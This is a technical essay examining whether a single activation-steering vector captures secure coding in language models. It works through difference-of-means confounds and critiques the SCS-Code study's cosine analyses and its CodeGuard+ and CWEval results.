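# Does a single steering direction capture secure coding, or a mix of correlated features?

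## What a steering direction is, and what it would mean for one to capture secure coding

A steering direction, or steering vector, is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to change what it writes. The method doesn't change the model's weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have used it to shift sentiment, truthfulness and the tendency to refuse requests. More recently, several groups have tried it on program code, because language models often write programs that work but that an attacker can exploit. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that roughly 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, was vulnerable.

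These groups start from examples of secure and insecure code. One derived its vector from multiple-choice comparisons of programs, another looked for a single direction behind ten kinds of cryptographic repair, and others tried to separate security from functional correctness, which is whether a program does what the task required. They usually name the resulting direction after a security concept. The name implies much more than the construction guarantees, and a few lines of arithmetic show why.

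### From examples to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. These activations form the residual stream, a running total that starts as an initial vector for each token. Every layer takes the current total as input and adds its output to it, and the total after the last layer determines the next token. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add a vector to the total too, and the later layers will process it with the rest.

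To find out what to add, researchers collect contrastive pairs: two examples that should differ only in the property of interest. For security, one program might paste a user's text straight into a database query, and its partner might pass the same text separately so that the database cannot mistake it for a command. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at a chosen layer and token. Write $\mathbf{h}(x)$ for the activation on example $x$, with $n$ secure examples $x_i^{+}$ and $n$ insecure ones $x_i^{-}$. The difference of means is

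$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}(x_i^{-})$$

and the steering step, at the same layer during generation, is

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ should push the model towards insecure code. For matched pairs, as Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, note, it makes no difference whether one subtracts the two averages or averages the differences within the pairs. The vector comes out the same.

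*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other common recipes: Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of a single pair of texts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, and Representation Engineering takes the principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. With a single pair, every difference between the two texts goes into the vector, including variable names. Averaging over many pairs cancels the differences that change from pair to pair, but not those that recur.

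The practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model stores recognisable concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. The idea comes from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues observed that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands close to the one for "queen". Park and colleagues later worked out a version for large language models. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect such structure. They show that training on next-token prediction with gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, favours linear representations in a simplified mathematical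 model of text. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims, about offsets between activations, about what a linear classifier can recover, and about how activations decompose into features. Some concepts also need more than one direction. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions.

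### Every confound enters the vector

Suppose the hypothesis holds in its additive form. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write it as

$$\mathbf{h}(x) = \sum_{c}\beta_c(x)\,\mathbf{r}_c + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(x)$$

where each $\mathbf{r}_c$ is a direction of length one for some feature $c$, $\beta_c(x)$ is the amount of that feature in example $x$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(x)$ is whatever the listed features leave over. Now put this into the difference of means. Averaging and subtracting are both linear, so they act on each feature separately:

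$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{c}\left(\bar\beta_c^{+} - \bar\beta_c^{-}\right)\mathbf{r}_c + \left(\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{+} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{-}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the secure set and the insecure set. The vector is the sum, over all features, of each feature's average difference between the two sets times that feature's direction. A feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out, so pairs in the same programming language should produce a vector that doesn't include the language. Every other feature stays in the vector. A property other than security that differs on average between the sets is a confound, and the formula treats it the same way as security because it depends only on how the sets differ, not on what the researcher meant them to represent.

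Take a model with just three relevant features, whose directions are perpendicular. Between the secure and the insecure examples the average difference is 1.0 for security, 0.8 for program length (the fixes add lines) and 0.6 for error handling (the people who wrote the fixes were careful in other ways too). The difference of means is then

$$\mathbf{v} = 1.0\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{security}} + 0.8\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{length}} + 0.6\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{errors}}$$

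Cosine similarity, $\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}/(\|\mathbf{a}\|\|\mathbf{b}\|)$, is the usual measure of how closely two vectors align. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. Here $\mathbf{v}$ has magnitude $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.8^2+0.6^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so its cosine with the security direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. If the researchers match the pairs for length, the middle term becomes zero and the cosine rises to $1/\sqrt{1.36}$, or 0.86. Matching for error handling as well would bring it to 1.

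The uncomfortable part is what happens to the accuracy. Suppose that within each set every feature varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and score examples by how far they lie along each candidate vector:

| Vector | Cosine with security | How often a random secure example outscores a random insecure one |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, unmatched pairs | 0.71 | 98% |
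| Difference of means, pairs matched for length | 0.86 | 95% |
| Pure security direction | 1.00 | 92% |

Length and error handling are extra clues to which of the two sets an example came from, so a vector that includes them separates the sets better than one that captures only security. A researcher who picks the vector that separates the sets best would therefore pick the worst security direction.

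Steering along this mixed direction with $\alpha = 1$ adds 0.8 units of length and 0.6 units of error handling for every unit of security. The model then writes longer programs that check more of their inputs, and some of those programs are safer just for that reason. If the number of vulnerabilities falls, we cannot tell from the drop alone which of the three terms caused it.

The example simplifies in two ways. First, it treats feature directions as perpendicular. A model has room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions and seems to represent far more features than that, so its feature directions overlap slightly, an arrangement the literature calls superposition. Even a perfectly matched set of pairs could therefore yield a vector that overlaps with, say, the direction for enterprise Java, because matching the pairs doesn't change the model's geometry. Second, the example assumes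 we know $\mathbf{r}_{\text{security}}$. Researchers use averaging because they don't know the true security direction, so no study of secure code can compute a value like the 0.71 directly. They have to infer it from how the vector behaves.

Experimenters can get around this when they plant the confound on purpose. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example prompts into five topics. They built steering vectors from a set with the natural mix of topics, and again from an equally large set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 46% lower, at 0.306 instead of 0.565. Subtracting the component along the known topic direction raised the score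 to 0.583. The method was a close variant of difference of means that measures each concept from the average of all the concepts instead of from a single contrasting set. The experiment was a deliberate toy with an extreme skew, so it does not show how badly a typical dataset is contaminated. It does confirm that the decomposition describes what happens in a real model, since the topic that dominated the data also appeared in the vector and made steering worse.

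The vector also picks up chance differences, because in a finite sample even a feature unrelated to security will differ slightly between the sets. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that difference-of-means vectors can include features irrelevant to the task because of this noise. More data reduces it. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors from 5 to 30 random samples varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. But vectors can agree this closely and still contain a confound. If all the secure programs are longer, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of a vector that mixes security with length.

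That leaves better pairs as the main remedy. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) explains that contrasting two alternatives for the same input reduces confounding from content. Some confounding can remain. Wendlinger and colleagues warn that hand-made pairs may trigger several unwanted concepts at once, and researchers can match only for the confounds they have thought of.

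### Four claims under one name

Someone who says a direction captures secure coding is making at least four claims: that the model's activations along the direction indicate how secure the code is, that adding the direction changes how secure the generated code is, that adding it changes little else, and that one direction does all this for every vulnerability type. Each claim can hold while the others fail, but researchers tend to show only one or two and imply the rest by calling the direction a "concept".

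The standard tool for reading a property is a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes an activation, computes a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ and calls the example secure if the score is positive. The useful evidence is its accuracy on vulnerability types, languages or datasets that were not used to build the direction. Examples that reverse the confounds, such as short secure programs and long insecure ones, are an even better test. Without such tests, high accuracy is weak evidence. In the three-feature example, if security varies twice as much within each set as before, with a standard deviation of 1.0, a probe can be accurate while mostly detecting length. The best possible linear probe weights each feature by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives 1.0 for security, 3.2 for length and 2.4 for error handling. It ranks a random pair correctly 94% of the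 time, but its cosine with security is only 0.24.

To show that a direction changes security, researchers have to generate programs for the same tasks with and without the vector and compare the vulnerability rates (the share of programs that a security checker flags). They also need a random vector of the same size as a control, because any large enough vector changes the code somehow. Probe results cannot replace this test. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions in three models, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. The range ran from a direction that corrects for the spread within each class, which makes a good probe, to the plain difference of means. They held the side effect on unrelated text constant, so that a direction could not score better just by being applied more strongly. In 59 of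 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was not the best for reading the concept, and it lay nearer to the difference of means. This mildly supports the current practice of steering with the difference of means, and it also means that a direction's quality as a probe is a poor guide to how well it will steer.

Steering sometimes fails even when a probe can detect the problem. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but gets wrong in some of its long chains of reasoning. A probe could pick out these failures, but 29 steering set-ups, tested on 1,273 questions, left accuracy unchanged. The same code successfully steered refusals in a control, so the null result does not come from a bug. The probe was weak, however. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared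 with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and it fell to 62.3% when both classes counted equally. Liu's explanation fits the decomposition above. About 88% of each failure vector lay along a general direction for right against wrong answers, and pushing along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

Even for a stronger signal such as truth, the features a probe relies on can differ from those that drive the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke a truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B into features from a learned dictionary. The list of features that weigh most in the probe overlapped by about 12% with the list of those that drive the model's answers. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. In *How Language Models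 Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction with the cleanest linear separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition.

Yao and colleagues point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores each as a list of 4,096 numbers. A steering vector is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while a probe is a rule that assigns a score to each point. Stretching an axis of the space lengthens displacements along it, but the probe's weights on that axis must shrink to keep the scores the same. The cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on a choice of lengths and angles that the linear representation hypothesis does not itself supply. Cosines between two steering vectors also depend on the coordinates, though this is less of a problem, and they are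 still useful evidence about a model as it stands.

A vector can also lower the vulnerability rate without containing a security feature. If extra error handling makes programs safer, for example, a vector for error handling will lower the rate.

A model can reach a vulnerability rate of zero by writing an empty file or leaving out the login page, so a fall in the rate could come from changes other than more secure coding. Showing that little else changed requires measuring functional correctness, length, syntax and the choice of libraries on the same programs, and also checking tasks where there was nothing to fix. Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect measure, the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, is a useful addition, but they note that equal disturbance on neutral text need not mean equal disturbance on the task.

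Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that a successful intervention can be badly misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, recognised valid inferences almost perfectly but never recognised a contradiction. They built a vector by subtracting the activations on failures from those on successes. Applying it only to the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%. Applying it to the inferences that the model already handled cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to valid inferences too. Success on contradictions had always coincided with giving that answer, so the vector had captured the answer and no logic. This result comes from one small model, and a larger one from Alibaba's Qwen family, which was poor at the valid inferences to begin with, improved on them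 under steering. Still, a secure-code vector could fail in the same way. If the secure halves of the pairs mostly avoid a dangerous function, the vector may just make the model avoid that function, and the damage would show up in programs that used it safely.

Tests for side effects cannot replace a measured gain in security, because a vector that changed nothing would pass them all.

The remaining claim is that one direction works for all vulnerability types. MITRE runs a catalogue of these types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which its guide *New to CWE* describes as a community-developed list of software and hardware weakness types. Each type has a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection (the database trick above) or CWE-787 for writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory. To test whether one direction works for all of them, researchers should build the direction without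 examples of one type, apply it to tasks where that type is likely to occur, and repeat this for every type. They should report each result separately, because in an average, a large gain on one common weakness can hide failures on nine others.

Pooling vulnerability types can also create the appearance of a general security concept where there is none. If the fixes for ten types correspond to ten perpendicular directions of equal length, they share no common security feature. The average of the ten directions still has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with each, so adding it pushes the model slightly towards every fix, and a benchmark covering the same ten types would show improvement on all of them. Leaving one type out of the average reveals the problem, because the average of the other nine has a cosine of zero with the tenth.

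But passing that test is not conclusive either. Suppose each of the ten fixes also adds 0.8 units of program length. Averaging shrinks the ten separate directions because they differ, but leaves the shared length component at full size, so the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.93 with length. It will transfer to a type it has never seen because the new fixes are longer too. Transfer therefore shows only that the vector captures something the types share. To tell whether that shared feature is security, the controls for reading and for side effects must be run on the held-out types as well.

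### Why security is a hard case

Wendlinger and colleagues treat a concept as a property that can be changed in isolation. For example, a recipe can be translated from English to German and stay the same recipe. It is less clear that a program can be made secure without changing in other ways. Some repairs come close, such as swapping one hash function for another, but others need a new check, a different library or an extra branch for bad input. In those cases, length and error handling are partly what makes the code secure, so a researcher who matches secure and insecure code on these features may remove some of the security too. Separating security from its confounds therefore takes some judgement.

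Security depends on what an attacker could do, so it is not a property of the text in the way that sentiment is. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* quotes the official definition of a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Those circumstances are often outside the snippet. For example, an ordinary random number generator is fine for shuffling a playlist but unsafe for making an encryption key, and the call can look identical in both programs.

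The fixes do not look alike either. Lu and colleagues drew up ten contrasts within cryptography alone. One replaces a fixed key with a random one, and another replaces a 1,024-bit RSA key with a 2,048-bit one. In others, the secure program runs 100,000 rounds of key derivation instead of 100, or reads a password from the system's environment instead of having it written in the source. No single token appears in all ten, and none of them resembles the repair of a memory error in C. If a model has one direction for all these fixes, that direction must represent something more abstract than the wording. This is possible and would be an interesting finding, but the variety of fixes is also a reason to suspect simpler explanations when a pooled vector appears to work.

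Wendlinger and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that code is easier to study in this way than truthfulness or hallucination because its flaws are localised and measurable. They reason that once a model has written a call to an unsafe function, the bug is there, whereas a model that answers a factual question wrongly may correct itself in the next sentence. That seems right for a flaw such as C's `gets`, which reads input without checking its length, and being able to run unit tests is an advantage when measuring functional correctness. The argument is weaker for flaws of omission, such as a missing permission check, because no specific token contains the flaw and whether a check is missing depends on who is supposed to have access.

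The results also depend on how security is measured. Like much of the field, Wendlinger and colleagues use static checkers (in their case, CodeQL and Sonar), which inspect source code without running it. A static checker looks for patterns described in its rules, so it misses flaws that no rule covers or that depend on how the program is deployed, and a program with only those flaws counts as secure. If the checker's results are used to sort the training examples, the vector reflects the gaps in its rules. A steered model whose output is scored by a checker can also score better by replacing an unsafe call that the checker recognises with an equally unsafe one that it does not.

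## One security vector from multiple-choice comparisons of code

Wendlinger and colleagues make the plainest claim that a single vector can capture code security. They argue that language models represent it as one general concept and are often "aware" of a flaw while writing it. Their method, SCS-Code (Security Concept Steering), adds the vector at one layer. They tested it on six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters: the general-purpose Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and the programming models CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder.

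### Reading the vector at an answer letter

The examples come from a synthetic dataset by CyberNative, which has over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected code for each language. The textbook recipe would run the model on the two programs separately. Wendlinger and colleagues instead put both into one prompt, label them (A) and (B), and end with the question "Which snippet do you choose, (A) or (B)?" They then supply the answer themselves, once with the letter of the secure program and once with the letter of the insecure one. The two inputs are identical up to that letter. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the activation at the letter, the vector over $n$ pairs is

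$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{sec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{h}(x_i, \text{secure letter}) - \mathbf{h}(x_i, \text{insecure letter})\right]$$

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format and used it for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. The format works because attention heads, which move information between tokens in each layer, can carry something about program A forward to the letter "A". The researchers also don't have to decide which of several hundred code tokens to read.

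The letter itself leaves a mark on the activation too. Let $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ be the difference between answering "A" and answering "B", whatever the programs are, and let $z_i$ be $+1$ if the secure program is A and $-1$ if it is B. The difference for pair $i$ is then

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{s}_i + z_i\boldsymbol{\ell}$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the part that depends on which program the letter stands for. If A were always secure, the vector would contain all of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. Wendlinger and colleagues shuffle the order so that each letter marks the secure program about half the time, a precaution that *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also takes. With 50 pairs, a random shuffle typically leaves an imbalance of $1/\sqrt{50}$, so about 14% of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ stays in the vector unless the researchers balance the letters exactly.

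*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that without the shuffle, steering can follow an answer's letter rather than its meaning. The researchers built vectors for social norms with fixed letters, so that C always meant "expected", and then reassigned the letters at test time. On NormBank, a dataset of situational norms, steering favoured the old letter over the old meaning under all five reassignments. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, it favoured the old meaning under all five.

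The answer letter also explains why security appears on the second principal component in the SCS-Code results. When Wendlinger and colleagues plot Llama 3.1's activations at layer 15, secure and insecure answers separate clearly along that component, while the first component, which captures the most variation, encodes which letter the model gave. Panickssery and colleagues saw the same thing and distinguished this "letter clustering" from the "behavioral clustering" they were looking for. The security claim is therefore not weakened by the separation appearing on the second component.

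It is harder to tell what the second component represents. The two answers in the example pair that Wendlinger and colleagues print differ in more than security, which weakens their argument that a separation must reflect an internal representation of security. The insecure program pastes the user's text into a shell command and runs it with `os.system`. The secure program uses a different library, passing the text as a separate argument to `subprocess.run`, and it also captures the output and prints it. In the prompt, a user presented as a researcher on Python code asks which snippet the model chooses, with no mention of security. A model that favours tidier or more modern code would produce different activations after the two letters without representing an attacker. The activations may also differ simply because the model was about to answer with one letter and not the other.

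### Agreement between languages and datasets

If a model has one concept of security, vectors from different languages should agree. Wendlinger and colleagues extracted separate vectors from Python, C++ and Java pairs and compared them at layer 15. They also compared the Python security vector with vectors for functional correctness and for hallucination, meaning made-up answers:

| Model | Python and Java | C++ and Java | Python and C++ | Security and correctness | Security and hallucination |
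|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.09 | -0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | -0.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 | n/a |
| CodeLlama | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.19 | -0.31 |
| StarCoder | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.30 | n/a |

Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers each usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so even the 0.58 between Llama 3.1's Java and Python vectors is substantial agreement. The two are still far from identical, since only about a third of the Java vector's squared length (0.58² ≈ 0.34) lies along the Python vector.

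Wendlinger and colleagues write that the Java and Python vectors should in theory be identical, because both programs in a pair use the same language and its effect cancels. They attribute the gap to noise and suspect length in particular, because the secure and insecure Java programs differ by 158.6 characters on average. But if one side is consistently longer, length is a confound, not noise. Length alone also cannot explain the gap. The same Java pairs give cosines of 0.84 to 0.88 with the Python vector in the three programming models, so the lower cosine of 0.58 in Llama 3.1 depends on the model as well as the data.

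The agreement rules out features specific to one language, such as the name of a Python library, but not features that languages share. The direction could still reflect the general appearance of careful code, or the question, which is the same for every pair.

Agreement between datasets is a better test, because code from different sources differs in its incidental features. Wendlinger and colleagues built two more Python vectors, one from pairs that a DeepSeek reasoning model generated and one from the training data of SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes models to write secure code. At layer 15, the three vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder. In Llama 3.1 the cosines are 0.73, 0.75 and 0.58, with the lowest between the vectors from the original dataset and SafeCoder. At layer 5 the cosines are much lower in both models, at 0.32 to 0.51, so the shared component takes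 several layers to form and is probably more than shared vocabulary. Wendlinger and colleagues call the effect of the dataset negligible, which is fair for StarCoder but not for Llama 3.1.

Their convergence test makes the Llama 3.1 figures harder to dismiss. They added pairs one at a time and compared the running average with the final vector. The two were around 99% aligned after about 50 pairs, and they conclude that 50 samples are enough to extract the concept. But the test shows only that the average has settled, and any confound that recurs from pair to pair would still be part of it. If the other two datasets settle as quickly, sampling noise cannot explain a cosine of 0.58, and the datasets have converged on different vectors.

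If the pairs scatter independently around their average, 99% alignment at 50 pairs implies that a single pair's difference already has a cosine of roughly 0.7 with the final vector. Nearly every pair must therefore share a large component, even though the dataset covers flaws as different as running user input through `eval` and mishandling memory. That component could be a general representation of security or something that the multiple-choice question produces every time.

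Fifty samples per class can also be enough outside security. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) built a direction that helps pruned reasoning models (models with many of their weights removed) finish their answers. In one of these models, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, and 50 samples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

### Security or the better answer

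The results so far are also consistent with the vector encoding something like "this is the better answer" rather than security. Every pair, in every language and dataset, has a preferable option, so such a vector would separate the two answers, agree across sources and converge quickly.

The correctness vector in the table above is a partial control for this. To build it, Wendlinger and colleagues took working programs from HumanEval-X, a set of programming exercises, inserted subtle bugs by hand, and ran the same multiple-choice extraction. If both vectors mostly encoded which answer is better, they should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.02 on Llama 3.1 and 0.44 on DeepSeek-Coder.

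For a rough estimate, suppose that a better-answer component makes up the same share of both vectors and that they have nothing else in common. Their cosine then equals that component's share of each vector's squared length, which is 2% on Llama 3.1 and 44% on DeepSeek-Coder. Taken at face value, the control nearly rules out a better-answer component as the explanation for the security vector on Llama 3.1, but not on DeepSeek-Coder.

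But the control works only if the model can tell the buggy program from the working one, and the study doesn't show that Llama 3.1 can. A general-purpose model of that size may well miss a subtle bug. If it does, its activations don't distinguish the better answer from the worse one, the "correctness" vector captures only incidental differences, and its cosine with the security vector will be near zero whatever the security vector contains. This would explain why the programming models, which are presumably better at spotting bugs, have higher cosines. Wendlinger and colleagues see the same pattern as encouraging, since a model in which security and correctness are aligned might improve on both at once. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) treats safety and correctness as separate targets from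 the start.

The hallucination column, which Wendlinger and colleagues include as a reference case unrelated to code, is harder to explain if the vector captures only security. A hallucination vector points from factual answers towards invented ones, and so from better answers to worse. Under the rival reading, its cosine with the security vector should therefore be negative. All three available values are negative, and each is larger in size than the same model's cosine with correctness. On Llama 3.1, the security vector has more in common with answering factually than with choosing code that works. The overlap is small, at 13% of the squared length on Llama 3.1 and 31% on CodeLlama under the same rough assumption, so this is only weak evidence for the rival reading.

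One piece of evidence suggests that the vector encodes more than multiple-choice answers. Wendlinger and colleagues computed the cosine between the security vector and the activation at every token of ordinary code, where there is no letter to choose. They showed a password-hashing function next to a version that uses MD5, an obsolete hash function. The three best-aligned tokens are in the secure version, and the three worst-aligned are in the insecure one. However, this is only one illustrated pair, and supporting the claim that models are aware of their flaws would require a detection rate on programs that the researchers did not pick.

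A cleaner test would ask which snippet is easier to attack, which makes the insecure program the right answer. The researchers would then compute a new vector, subtracting in the same order as before. It should still point from insecure to secure programs if the original vector encodes security, but reverse if the original encodes the right answer. Pairs in which the secure program fails at its task would also distinguish these two interpretations.

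### What the vector does to generated code

Before steering any code, Wendlinger and colleagues tested the vector on multiple-choice questions. Adding it changed the model's answers, mostly at layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1, and pushing the model towards the insecure option was easier than pushing it towards the secure one. They then steered generation at the layer with the largest effect, which was 12 or 13 for most of the models. Panickssery and colleagues found that all seven of their behaviours peaked around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, so a peak there is not specific to security.

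A steering vector that works in the format it was extracted from may not work in other formats. Gao and colleagues retested published vectors for Llama 2 and found that the refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in free text. The formats differ even more for SCS-Code, whose vector is extracted at the answer letter after a comparison of two programs, then added at every token of a single program.

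The main benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 tasks in Python and C/C++ that cover 34 CWE types. Unit tests decide whether a program works, and it counts as insecure if either CodeQL or Sonar flags it. All models received a vector from 50 Python pairs, at a strength of $\alpha = 1$. In the table, each cell gives the score without steering and then with it, in percent, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Programs that work | Secure, among those that work | Work and are secure |
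|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

On Llama 3.1, the model used for most of the concept analysis, the "security" vector raises security among working programs by 0.4 points, well within the 95% margins of 1.3 and 1.5. It raises the share of programs that work by 2.9 points, which is outside the margins. The joint score therefore improves mostly because more programs work.

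This result also casts doubt on the cosine of 0.02. The security vector raised correctness despite being almost perpendicular to the correctness vector, so either the correctness vector failed to capture much of what makes programs work, or the security vector improves correctness in some other way.

The programming models respond differently. Steering raises CodeLlama's security among working programs by 5.4 points but lowers its correctness by 2.4, while DeepSeek-Coder gains on both. For StarCoder, adding the vector raises security among working programs by 4.7 points and leaves correctness unchanged. Subtracting it lowers security by 5.3 points but raises correctness by 2.6. Subtracting a vector for generally better code should not raise correctness, so this result is the best evidence in the study that the vector has a component specific to security.

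Even so, StarCoder's joint score barely moves, which is possible because the security figure for working programs gives a task with one working program as much weight as a task with ten. The pattern does not hold on Llama 2, where security among working programs rises whether Wendlinger and colleagues add the vector (to 50.1%) or subtract it (to 47.1%).

As a control, Wendlinger and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length. The results were close to the unsteered model: 75.6% of programs worked, 60.9% of the working ones were secure, and 49.0% were both. SCS-Code scores higher than this control on correctness and on the joint score, but on security among working programs, its 61.9% and the control's 60.9% have overlapping margins. On this model, then, the vector's advantage over random ones is mainly in correctness. There is no such control for DeepSeek-Coder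 and CodeLlama, where the security gains are clearer.

Random vectors are also a weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction that affects the model's behavior, so steering with one mostly tests whether the size of the push explains the effect. Testing whether the vector has to represent security would require steering with another meaningful vector. The obvious candidate is the correctness vector, which Wendlinger and colleagues had already built.

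They did vary the steering strength on Llama 3.1:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Programs that work | Secure, among those that work | Secure, among distinct programs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 73.1 | 57.8 | 62.7 |
| -2 | 76.3 | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| -1 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 65.2 |
| 0 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| 1 | 78.8 | 61.9 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 74.3 | 59.9 | 67.4 |

The middle column falls steadily as the strength goes from 0 to -3, by 3.8 points in total. So the direction seems related to security on this model too, though subtracting it has most of the effect. At positive strengths, the gain peaks at 0.6 points and then turns into a loss.

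The last column keeps rising up to $\alpha = 3$, even though fewer programs work at that setting and a smaller share of the working ones is secure. Judged by this measure alone, which ignores whether programs work, security would appear to rise steadily with steering strength, and the strongest setting would look best. When Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security at the top of the file instead of steering, StarCoder reached a security rate of 81.7%, but only 19.6% of its programs worked, and many outputs contained only comments.

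The scores for SCS-Code on Mistral in that comparison are unreliable. They almost exactly match CodeLlama's unsteered scores from the main results, which looks like a copying error. As printed, SCS-Code trails SafeCoder on the joint score by 42.2% to 49.0%, but Mistral's own figure of 48.7% would make the two nearly tied.

### A benchmark that runs the programs

CodeGuard+ scores security with static checkers, which miss some flaws. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of a program that allocates memory and uses the returned pointer without checking that the allocation succeeded. Another benchmark, CWEval, avoids this problem by running the programs against security tests. CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages and covers 31 CWE types, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation.

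The vector does better on CWEval, including with Llama 3.1. Steering raises the share of Llama 3.1's programs that work from 33.3% to 37.2%, and the share that both work and pass the security tests from 13.6% to 16.8%. Dividing the second share by the first gives the share of working programs that are also secure, which rises from 41% to 45%. On CodeGuard+, it rises from 65% to 67%. The other three models that Wendlinger and colleagues tested on CWEval gain more by this measure. DeepSeek-Coder goes from 40% to 49%, Mistral from 42% to 47% and CodeLlama from 47% to 52%, though all three produce slightly fewer working programs with steering.

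These results make it less likely that SCS-Code only teaches models to pass a static checker. They also show that the vector transfers to other programming languages, because it comes only from Python pairs and CWEval includes C, C++, Go and JavaScript. However, the ratios have no error margins of their own, and the random-vector control covers only CodeGuard+. The Llama 3.1 gain on CWEval is encouraging, but it would be easier to interpret if compared with a random vector's result on the same tasks.

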